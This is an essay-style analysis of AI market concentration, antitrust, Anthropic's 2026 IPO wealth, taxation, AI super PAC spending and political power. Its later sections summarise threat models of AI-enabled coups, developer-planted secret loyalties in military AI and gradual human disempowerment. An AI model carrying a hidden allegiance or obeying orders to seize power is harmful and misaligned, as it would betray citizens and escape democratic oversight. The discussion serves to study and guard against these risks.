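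The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". By contrast, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

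Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance from the authorities. One recommended prompt use of business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The same expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Letters seem the better option for sharing research or test results. A law would be a safer way to limit development than an exemption, because the companies would not set the terms among themselves.

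### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A limit that applied only to the leaders would probably reduce their market power. If the leaders stopped improving their models for three months and their competitors didn't, the best open-weight models would almost catch up, putting downward pressure on prices. The Code archived a post that defends Anthropic with this argument, saying the company wants to slow the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

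That defence weakens as the followers approach the frontier, where they would face the same limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* criticises Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail safety tests as a way to protect incumbents from open models. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on China, whose developers make the best open-weight models. There are security reasons for both policies, but together with a slowdown they could preserve the leaders' position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

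By contrast, if several developers reached a ceiling on capability, none could charge extra for a better model, and they would have to compete on price and service. Customers would pay less for the models they had but miss out on better ones. To enforce the ceiling, someone would have to know how capable each developer's unreleased models were. If the developers shared that information directly, each would learn how little competition it faced from the others. An independent body could collect it instead and publish only whether each company was within the limit.

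Slower AI progress would also delay some of the harm from what AI can do, giving the translator in the $30 task more time to find other work. Subscribers suing over the slowdown have no reason to count that benefit.

### Would more competition make AI less safe?

Competition can make it expensive for AI developers to be cautious. If a lead is worth $500 million a month, as in the earlier example, a developer that spent two extra months testing a model while its rivals caught up could lose $1 billion. A monopolist would lose much less, because most of its customers would stay. Felstead calls this a collective action problem, in which every developer might prefer to slow down but none wants to do it alone. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no developer paused.

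But a monopolist's customers can't leave if it is careless. Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, because job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and those companies then take more interest in the same practices. This pressure works best for risks that employees and customers notice and care about, and does much less to protect people who have never used the model but would suffer from a cyberattack carried out with it.

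CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that having several developers would make the United States more resilient to technological surprises. If everyone depended on one model, a single hidden flaw could affect every hospital and bank that used it. Several developers can also find faults in each other's claims. But each additional frontier developer is another organisation that could make a catastrophic mistake, so the best number of developers for reducing dependence on one model may be too many for limiting the risk of such a mistake.

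More competition would therefore probably increase the pressure to release models early, but protecting a monopoly is a poor way to relieve that pressure. Binding safety rules for every frontier developer would reduce the advantage of neglecting safety and still let developers compete on price. Airlines, for example, follow common safety standards but set their own fares. The comparison is imperfect because regulators know far more about testing aircraft than frontier models. Google could also afford an expensive test more easily than a newcomer could.

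## Who has grown rich from AI, and from what kind of income

A company can obey competition law and still make its owners very rich. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 that day and fell 8.5 per cent the next, to $88.91.

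After the fall, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion, still more than at its offer price, if the count includes shares that holders of options and convertible notes can still claim (about 18 billion shares in all). *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) makes the fall look much worse by reporting a drop from $1.5 trillion to $1.175 trillion. The first of those figures seems to include the shares that can still be claimed, while the second covers only the 13 billion or so already issued.

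### Who owns Anthropic

| Owner | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (options and share awards) | about 2.9 billion | about $235 billion |
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders | about 1.68 billion | about $139 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | $94 billion |

Earlier private investors hold much of the rest. Amazon and Google together had paid roughly $51 billion for shares worth $308 billion, and Amazon also has notes that could turn into another $128 billion of shares, according to the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

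*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million shares. The staff figure is based on filing data in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares in other awards. The public bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), about 6 per cent of the larger share count.

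The figures for individual employees are estimates. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports that, at the $83 price, the investment firm Hill put the average at more than $44 million per employee and counted 598 employees with at least $100 million. Smith mentions only 350 to 400 people with at least $100 million.

Voting power at Anthropic isn't proportional to wealth. Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the board.

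### SpaceX, OpenAI and Nvidia

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the listing made Elon Musk the first trillionaire. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI but also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so only part of his fortune comes from AI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Smith says it is aiming for $1.25 trillion when it lists.

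AI is adding to a concentration of wealth that began decades before the AI boom. By one measure that Rattner (2026) cites in *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era*, the richest 0.01 per cent of Americans held 2.5 per cent of the country's wealth in 1978 and 12.1 per cent in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the eighth-richest American, and Rattner points out that the seven people ahead of him also founded technology companies. But several, such as Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Michael Dell, were billionaires long before the boom.

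### Do 5,300 people own more than 45 million families?

According to a chart that the financier Steve Rattner posted on the day Anthropic listed, the company's founders and staff, about 5,300 people, had holdings worth $433 billion, roughly the same as the $432 billion held by the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families.

The arithmetic is correct at the $97.17 closing price, with $163 billion for the founders and $270 billion for the staff, but not at the next day's lower share price, which reduced the total to about $395 billion. (Fore's figure of about $350 billion at $88 a share seems too low.) The staff's $270 billion is before tax, and some of it probably depends on employees staying for several more years.

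The other half of the comparison, the families' combined wealth, is an odder measure because many poor families owe more than they own, and their debts cancel out other families' savings in the total. Cooke (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s ‘45 Million Families’ Wealth Stat Misleads*, objects that a similar claim would be true of anyone who isn't in debt. He writes that, by the same reasoning, Senator Bernie Sanders, with an estimated $1 million to $3 million, has more than 38 million families combined. If Cooke's and Rattner's figures are both right, the poorest 38 million families have almost nothing combined, and the next 7 million have nearly all of the $432 billion, an average of about $62,000 each.

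So Rattner's claim was true for a day, but it depended as much on poor families' debts as on Anthropic's success. Rattner blames the recent losses of the poorest quarter on inflation, falling car values and the cost of debt, not on AI. A share of national wealth is a better measure because debts distort it less. American households own about $186 trillion, judging by Federal Reserve figures that Herbst cites. Anthropic's founders and staff would have about 0.2 per cent of that, though they are about 0.002 per cent of American adults.

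### What a price of $1.5 trillion implies

Nearly all of this wealth depends on profits that Anthropic hasn't made yet. A share is worth the money investors expect to get from it, reduced to allow for waiting and risk. If they want a return of 10 per cent a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today. For a company whose profit will grow by 4 per cent a year for ever, the formula is:

value = next year's profit / (0.10 − 0.04)

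To be worth $1.5 trillion on this basis, Anthropic would need a profit of $90 billion next year, but it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. If shareholders instead receive nothing for ten years, the company would have to be worth $3.9 trillion after those ten years to give them a return of 10 per cent a year. That would require an annual profit of about $233 billion, more than three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

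A profit of that size could come from modest sales at a high margin or enormous sales at a low one.

| Operating margin | Revenue needed for a $233 billion profit |
|---|---|
| 62 per cent (Nvidia's in the year to January 2025) | $376 billion |
| 15 per cent (Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter) | $1.6 trillion |
| 1 per cent (Goldstein and Salib's imagined AI companies of 2045) | $23 trillion |

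Goldstein and Salib's more equal world would be very bad for Anthropic's shareholders. Each company would make a profit of $100 billion, a 1 per cent margin on $10 trillion of revenue. By the same formula, each would be worth about $1.7 trillion in 2045, but only about $270 billion today. People who paid $83 a share were therefore betting against that scenario, unless they expected very large profits before 2045.

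Investors could be expecting market power or a lasting lead in quality. They could also be expecting ordinary returns on a vast amount of capital, but that would not explain the share price. Suppose Anthropic raises $100 billion to build data centres that earn exactly the 10 per cent investors require. The data centres are worth the $100 billion that the new investors paid, so existing shareholders are no richer.

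Cash explains only a small part of Anthropic's value. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still had $131 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that it expected to keep another $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale, which makes about $250 billion in cash. The other $1.25 trillion of its value is what investors will pay for profits above an ordinary return.

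Such profits depend on something that rivals can't quickly copy. Few models stay among the best for their price for long, so investors presumably expect Anthropic either to keep renewing its lead or to keep its customers when it falls behind. A company can charge more than its costs because its product is better or because it has shut out its rivals, but customers get something extra for their money only when the product is better.

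Investors may also be overvaluing the company. Gerry Tsoukalas, a management professor at Oxford, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If the shares are overpriced, anyone who sells before the price falls gets rich at the buyer's expense, and that gain has little to do with innovation or market power. Little of this had happened by the time of the listing, when existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock.

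### The case that the fortunes reward innovation

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers as lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and that their profits then shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

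The monopolist in the $30 task keeps a much larger share, $12 of the $27 that the AI saves, or 44 per cent. If Anthropic is more like Nordhaus's innovators and keeps 2.2 per cent, its $1.25 trillion implies a total gain of about $57 trillion, nearly all of it for other people. Even if Anthropic kept ten times that share, others would still gain more than $4 trillion.

People also take risks because they might make a fortune. If ten investors each put $10 billion into a different developer, and nine lose everything while the tenth ends up with $100 billion, the group has only broken even. Looking only at the winner's huge return leaves out the nine failures. Taking away most of the winner's gain would make the next ten investors less willing to invest.

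But Nordhaus measured an average across the American economy, and AI could be an exception. His figure is low partly because competitors soon copied most innovations. If AI that speeds up AI research kept one developer ahead for decades, that developer could keep a much larger share. His estimate also covers only how the gains are divided between innovators and everyone else, so it doesn't show how many workers lose income. The translator in the $30 task loses $15 whether the developer keeps 2 per cent of the saving or 44 per cent.

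### The case that they are rent

If rent is any income above what is needed to keep people and money where they are, a large part of these fortunes is almost certainly rent. Anthropic's founders would very likely have started the company even if the most they could hope for was $2 billion each instead of $20 billion.

Employees' fortunes also come mostly from shares that happened to soar, rather than from wages. Smith quotes Andrew Benson's estimates that, if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, employees hired in 2024 would have an average of $200 million to $300 million each, and those hired in 2026 only $10 million to $20 million, though many of them presumably do similar work. The early recruits took a bigger risk, but most of the gap must come from the rise in the share price after they joined.

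Amazon and Google earn several kinds of income from Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Some of that covers chips and electricity, some is an ordinary return on data centres, and, while computing power is short, some is probably scarcity rent. Cloud companies, including Microsoft, also keep a commission when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. Those sales produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If developers could reach those customers just as easily without the marketplaces, competition would limit the commission.

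Nvidia, with its 62 per cent margin, is the clearest case of a company that has already earned rent, probably a mixture of monopoly and scarcity rent.

Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America goes further, telling Fore that the new rich are getting richer "at the expense of everyone else". For Anthropic, this is mostly a prediction. The company took in less than $29 billion in the second and third quarters combined and spent about as much as it earned, so overcharged customers can't be the source of $433 billion of paper wealth. That wealth comes from investors who expect large profits later. Ivanhoe will have a strong case if Anthropic makes those profits by charging far more than its costs for work that rivals would do equally well. But if the profits come from selling something that nobody else can offer, customers will still be better off than they would have been without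 the company.

Public contributions complicate the claim that the founders earned all of their wealth. Herbst has argued that if the American government had taken shares in Musk's companies when it funded them, as a venture capitalist would, taxpayers would now own trillions of dollars of stock. AI developers likewise relied on published research and on text written by millions of people, most of whom received nothing for it. This argument is about who deserves the money, and it would apply equally if AI were sold at cost, although there would then be much less money to distribute.

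### Promises to give it away

Fore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He and the other six founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. At $83 a share, the promised shares would be worth about $111 billion in total, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

If they keep the promise, it will be one of the largest acts of philanthropy ever. Rich people vary widely in how much they give. Rattner calculates that the investor George Soros has given away 76 per cent of his fortune, while Huang has given $200 million and Musk $500 million. These figures exclude gifts to private foundations that the foundations have not passed on. The pledge could also do good sooner than a tax that Congress might never pass.

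But a founder who puts $16 billion into a foundation and chooses its trustees may still decide how the money is used, such as which diseases researchers study or which policy institutes can hire. Donors also have no duty to help the people AI has harmed. The founders could spend the money saving many lives in poor countries, which might well be its best use, and leave translators displaced by AI with nothing. And the pledge covers only the founders, who hold less than a tenth of the company on the larger share count.

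### Taxing AI listings

The listing prompted calls for higher taxes. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, wants a tax code that does less to preserve great wealth among a few people. In Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026), campaigners demanded taxes on the fortunes that AI listings create, partly because they feared the owners would spend the money on politics.

American tax law is favorable to founders. Staff usually owe income tax when their awards turn into shares, but founders owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and they can borrow against the shares in the meantime. If they die before selling, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain, though large estates pay a separate tax.

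A tax at listing would close that gap, but the amount owed would depend heavily on one day's price. If the government took 10 per cent of the value of each founder's holding at the first day's close, each founder would owe about $2.3 billion. If the shares later fell to $20, that payment would equal almost half the holding's new value. The government could avoid this by taking 24 million shares from each founder instead of cash, so that it gained or lost along with them.

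A company could also avoid the tax by not listing. Anthropic stayed private for five years, and a tax on going public would give the next developer a reason to wait longer. Small investors would then miss more of the growth. Taxing large gains every year, whether or not the company is listed, would remove this incentive, but someone would have to value private companies. Ending the exemption for gains held until death would be simpler and would not depend on a listing, though it might take decades to raise much from young founders.

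The usual objection, that such taxes discourage innovation, seems weak for founders. Someone with a 1 in 100 chance of making $20 billion has an expected gain of $200 million, or $100 million after a 50 per cent tax. The objection is stronger for investors, who can invest elsewhere if gains on the winners no longer cover losses on the failures. A tax that spared an ordinary return and let investors deduct their losses would do less harm, because it would fall mainly on economic rent.

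A one-time 10 per cent tax on the whole $433 billion would raise about $43 billion, or $960 for each of Rattner's 45 million families, which would be useful but not transformative. The tax would also miss landowners and power companies that gained from the same AI but are not considered AI companies.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) also mentions Senator Sanders's proposal for public ownership stakes. A stake would pay the public as long as the company did well, whether its profit came from better AI or a lack of rivals. But if the government owned a tenth of the monopolist in the $30 task, it would collect $1.20 of every $12 overcharge, and it would lose that income if its own competition authority brought the price down.

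## When economic concentration becomes political power

A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect it from competition. Companies can give politicians other reasons, such as campaign money or the prospect of a well-paid job. If a company uses this influence to keep rivals out, its customers pay for the lobbying that keeps prices high.

AI could also bring political power without any lobbying. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, whoever controlled it would need the consent of far fewer people. A company can buy influence with profits from oil as easily as with profits from AI, but replacing soldiers and officials requires AI that can do their jobs. That could happen even if the companies selling the AI made hardly any profit.

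### Zingales's loop

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) argues that market power increases both a company's ability to influence politics and its need to do so. He calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. In this circle, money buys political power, which brings in more money.

A firm's need for political influence comes from having profits to lose. With a billion sales a year, the monopolist in the $30 task makes $12 billion in annual profit. A law that let rivals in could wipe that out, so spending $100 million to cut the chance of such a law by one percentage point would pay for itself within a year. A firm that already sells at $3 has no such profit to defend. Zingales adds that companies have more to fear from the government if they owe their position to luck or to arriving first, because taking their profits would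 do little damage to the economy.

A company's ability to influence government comes partly from having few rivals. A law that helps ten equal firms gives each of them only a tenth of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. Influence also depends on the company's prospects, because an official will value the hint of a future job only if the company is likely to survive. As US Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin worked hard to persuade his fellow Democrats to loosen a banking law that restricted Citigroup. He left office in July 1999, and Citigroup hired him that October for $15 million a year, an offer no small bank could have made. His hiring doesn't prove that there was a deal.

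Companies spend little on visible lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. Zingales suggests that companies can win cheaply because the public is rarely organised against them, so one should judge their influence by what they get. That is hard to do, as his example of Google shows. The Federal Trade Commission dropped a case against Google although its staff believed the company had broken the law, and people from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. But the commission closed the case in January 2013, so at least some of those visits came too late to affect it.

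The loop requires market power, though not a complete monopoly. Other kinds of economic power can also bring political influence. Zingales gives the example of a town's main employer, whose wishes matter to local politicians even if it sells its products in a highly competitive market elsewhere. A data-centre company that pays most of a county's property tax would be in a similar position. A rich person can also fund campaigns without controlling any market.

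### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Federal law has barred American companies from giving money directly to federal candidates since 1907. But companies and their owners can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, political committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter of that year, Anthropic took in that much about every ten hours.

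Most of the spending came from two opposing networks. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced much of it through Federal Election Commission (FEC) records.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
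| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Sledge puts the networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, which is a little less than the total of Stan's figures but still 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

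Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. This condition only partly limits campaign spending. If a group has $10 million to spend as it likes and receives another $10 million for research, it can spend on campaigning what it would have spent on research.

Leading the Future (2026) told the FEC that it began the year with $39.3 million, raised $25.2 million by the end of March, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. A $12.5 million gift from Andreessen, listed by the tracker Citation Needed, made up about half of what it raised.

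These filings don't cover the whole network. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates, including nonprofits, started the year with $70 million, about $31 million more than the main committee declared. One affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

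The general election went badly for the networks. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that one of them, Building the Future, spent all of its $2.51 million on her. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

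The money may have bought influence without changing who won. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of Leading the Future's money went to candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway but may still be grateful. A donor who wants a friend on one committee doesn't need to change who controls Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The threat of spending can also influence lawmakers, and if one drops a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign, the election results won't show it. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides also spent money on state elections.

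Zingales thinks companies have the most political influence when the public isn't paying attention. By November 2026 the public was paying a lot of attention to data centres, so the AI industry's political spending was less likely to succeed in the midterms than it would be on an obscure clause in a tax bill.

The donations are also weak evidence for Zingales's loop. Andreessen and Horowitz are investors, and Anthropic had spent about as much as it earned that year. The money came largely from people who were already rich and from investors hoping for future profits, not from overcharged customers. Wealth concentration could therefore give the AI industry political influence even if competition kept all AI prices down to cost.

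### AI-enabled coups

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle, because it will become able to do these people's work and those who control it could make it obey orders that humans would refuse. If both premises are true, a small group could take over a country without broad support, even an established democracy.

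| What the group has | How it could help them seize power | Does it need a monopoly? |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that follows only the leader's orders | No, the leader could buy it from any supplier |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Someone at a developer builds in a hidden allegiance, and the army or government then adopts the system | No, but the army must rely heavily on that developer |
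| Exclusive access to powerful AI | A few people use far better AI than anyone else has to plan, hack or design weapons | It needs a large lead in capability, not a large market share |

AI soldiers are dangerous partly because they would behave alike. If one human soldier in ten would refuse to fire on a crowd, an army of 100,000 contains 10,000 who would refuse, and they may persuade others. If the same AI model controls 100,000 drones, either nearly all of them will fire or nearly none will. This uniformity could also protect people, because if the developer successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, the army could not take part in a coup.

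Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose each provider's system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a secret loyalty. If an army uses one provider, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 10 per cent. If it uses three, that chance drops to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least part of the army is compromised rises to 27 per cent. Using several providers is safer only if the uncompromised systems could stop a compromised one.

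A developer could have exclusive access to powerful AI while selling very little, so a concentration index based on sales would not reveal the danger. Korinek and Vipra nevertheless connect this danger to market structure. They write that if AI could do any work, the market for models "would be the entire economy", and concentration in it would probably bring an "unprecedented accumulation of power" to whoever controlled the AI. They therefore see competition policy as a check on power as well as on prices. This is convincing for exclusive access, because a developer with close rivals has less of a lead to exploit. It doesn't help against a president with AI soldiers, because a government could buy them in a competitive market and still misuse them.

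The argument's weakest point is its first premise, at least for now. Writing a plan for a coup is much easier than holding a capital city, which would take large numbers of reliable machines. Human soldiers would also still be armed while the government was replacing them. The risk grows as armies hand more of their work to machines, so a country could still set limits before that happens.

### Gradual disempowerment

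Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power in which nobody plots anything. They start from the point that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, which AI could replace. Four further steps complete the argument:

1. People also influence these systems directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and replacing their work weakens this influence too.
2. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
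3. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when companies use economic power to change laws.
4. People could eventually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

Governments need people for more than taxes. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and those officers have families among the protesters. Judges and clerks can apply a harsh law gently. A government that replaced all these people with AI might run more smoothly, with less crime and less petty corruption, and its citizens might not notice how much influence they had lost until they disagreed with it.

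No step in this argument requires a monopoly or even a small number of firms. A ministry with fifty AI suppliers would replace its clerks sooner than one facing a monopolist, because AI would cost less. Competition between countries adds to the pressure, since a government that insists on human officers may fear losing a war to one that doesn't. Only the third step, in which economic power changes laws, resembles Zingales's loop. Powerful companies could speed up the process by lobbying, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to happen anyway. The companies' owners might not end up in charge either, because they too could hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast for them to follow.

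The main objection to such scenarios is that people would presumably react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the scenarios assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their power. The votes against data centres suggest that this assumption may not hold. A town that rejects one may only push it into the next county, but a country whose voters felt the same way could slow progress a lot. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters have to act while their votes still matter, and that each country will be reluctant to slow down alone. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

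### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. They expect AI to remove the first reason by doing people's work and to weaken the second by helping governments watch and control them. Governments would then have little incentive to look after their citizens.

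Suppose, for example, that it costs the government $100,000 to educate a child, who later pays an extra $300,000 in taxes as a result. Even a selfish government would pay for the schooling. If AI pushed wages down so far that the extra tax was only $20,000, the government would need another reason to pay for it, such as wanting the parents' votes.

Drago and Laine's evidence comes from countries that live on natural resources, where governments can get rich without taxing anyone's work. Many of these governments treat their people badly, but the results vary widely. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had the same autocrat throughout. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political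 scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, explain Oman's generosity partly by its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine worry that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that fear.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is more reassuring than they allow, since most rich countries are closer to Norway's position than to Equatorial Guinea's. They reply that oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and that oil eventually runs out, whereas advanced AI would remove the need for those people and would not run out.

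Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend that heavily on AI companies for revenue, Drago and Laine would expect them to start neglecting their people.

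Drago and Laine expect a few AI developers, chipmakers and governments to control most of the income from AI, but their argument would also work with thousands of owners. If AI were sold at cost, governments might get most of their revenue from landowners and power companies instead, and schools would still be a bad investment for governments. Having few owners would mainly make it easier for those owners to strike a bargain with the government at everyone else's expense.

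The Intelligence Curse recommends stronger democratic institutions, but says that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable". It also recommends spreading AI widely, in forms that make people more useful instead of replacing them. This might protect people against someone else having exclusive access to powerful AI, but it would do less for their incomes. A translator who owned a copy of the AI in the $30 task could earn only about $3 a page with it, because everyone else could use the same AI at that price.

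### Who could hold the companies back?

Governments have some advantages over companies, including courts, police and the power to tax. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).) Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

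The accord shows that a government can get fierce rivals to accept the same deadlines, but the commitments are voluntary, so it doesn't show that the government could make them do something they strongly opposed. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient with a company that pays them and can replace them. Even a strict safety audit would not lower a $15 price or stop a company's owners from funding campaigns.

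Companies can also limit each other's political influence. In the Bores race, voters heard from both sides because two groups of AI investors and executives disagreed. If OpenAI had been the only large developer, Bores would probably have had much less money behind him. But rivals check each other only where their interests differ. The leading developers have jointly asked for an exemption from antitrust law, and all of them would gain from lower taxes on data centres. Zingales similarly argues that as companies in an industry get larger, fewer conflicting interests remain within it, which makes the industry stronger against consumers.

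A government strong enough to control these companies might itself be dangerous. Zingales wants a "goldilocks" balance, in which the state is strong enough to enforce the law but too weak to take whatever it wants. In a reply to his paper, AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that he overlooks that a government could control companies without formally owning them. This matters more with AI, because a president who could threaten to break up a developer might ask it for a model that obeys only the president.

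Breaking up a company leaves its power in private hands, but the smaller companies that result may find it harder to resist an unlawful government demand. Zingales describes how the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, sued the Securities and Exchange Commission to block a rule on board elections and won. He presents this as an example of excessive corporate power, but large companies could use the same money and lawyers to resist a government that was abusing its power. A start-up with six months of cash could not fight for long. Several large developers would be better placed to resist than either one giant or a hundred small firms, although they would charge somewhat more than the hundred.

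### Do safety rules keep rivals out?

Critics of Anthropic say it supports safety rules because those rules would keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

A large developer can benefit from a costly rule if the rule burdens its smaller rivals more. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and paperwork. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year, so the rule would cost it 0.03 per cent of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to spend 40 per cent of it. Korinek and Vipra warn that the documentation requirements in the European Union's AI Act could weigh most heavily on smaller companies. They add that the Act could help newcomers by making established developers reveal more about what their models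 can and can't do.

Leading AI companies don't all support safety rules, so a wish to keep rivals out can't explain their behaviour in general. OpenAI's president helped to fund the campaign against Bores, while Anthropic backed the network that supported him. Both companies are large enough to afford the paperwork, so if keeping rivals out were the main reason for supporting the rules, one would expect both to do so.

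It could still be true of Anthropic, whose customers may value its reputation for safety more if the government endorses the same standards. But the other side's position also suits its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups, which would spend less complying with a single light set of rules than with fifty state laws, and OpenAI would avoid some costs too. Since both positions benefit their backers, self-interest doesn't help much in judging which side is right.

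Actions that weaken a company's competitive position are better evidence of its motives than donations. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, it gave its rivals time to catch up, which a company trying to exclude them would not normally do. A sceptic could reply that a short delay is a small sacrifice to make stricter rules look reasonable. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic supported a rule that applied to itself but exempted its smaller competitors.

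Many rules could work that way. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models apply above a threshold of computing power, so a start-up that adapts a small model may be exempt. A growing company might stay just below a threshold to avoid the rules, but the threshold would still remove most of the unfairness in the $20 million example.

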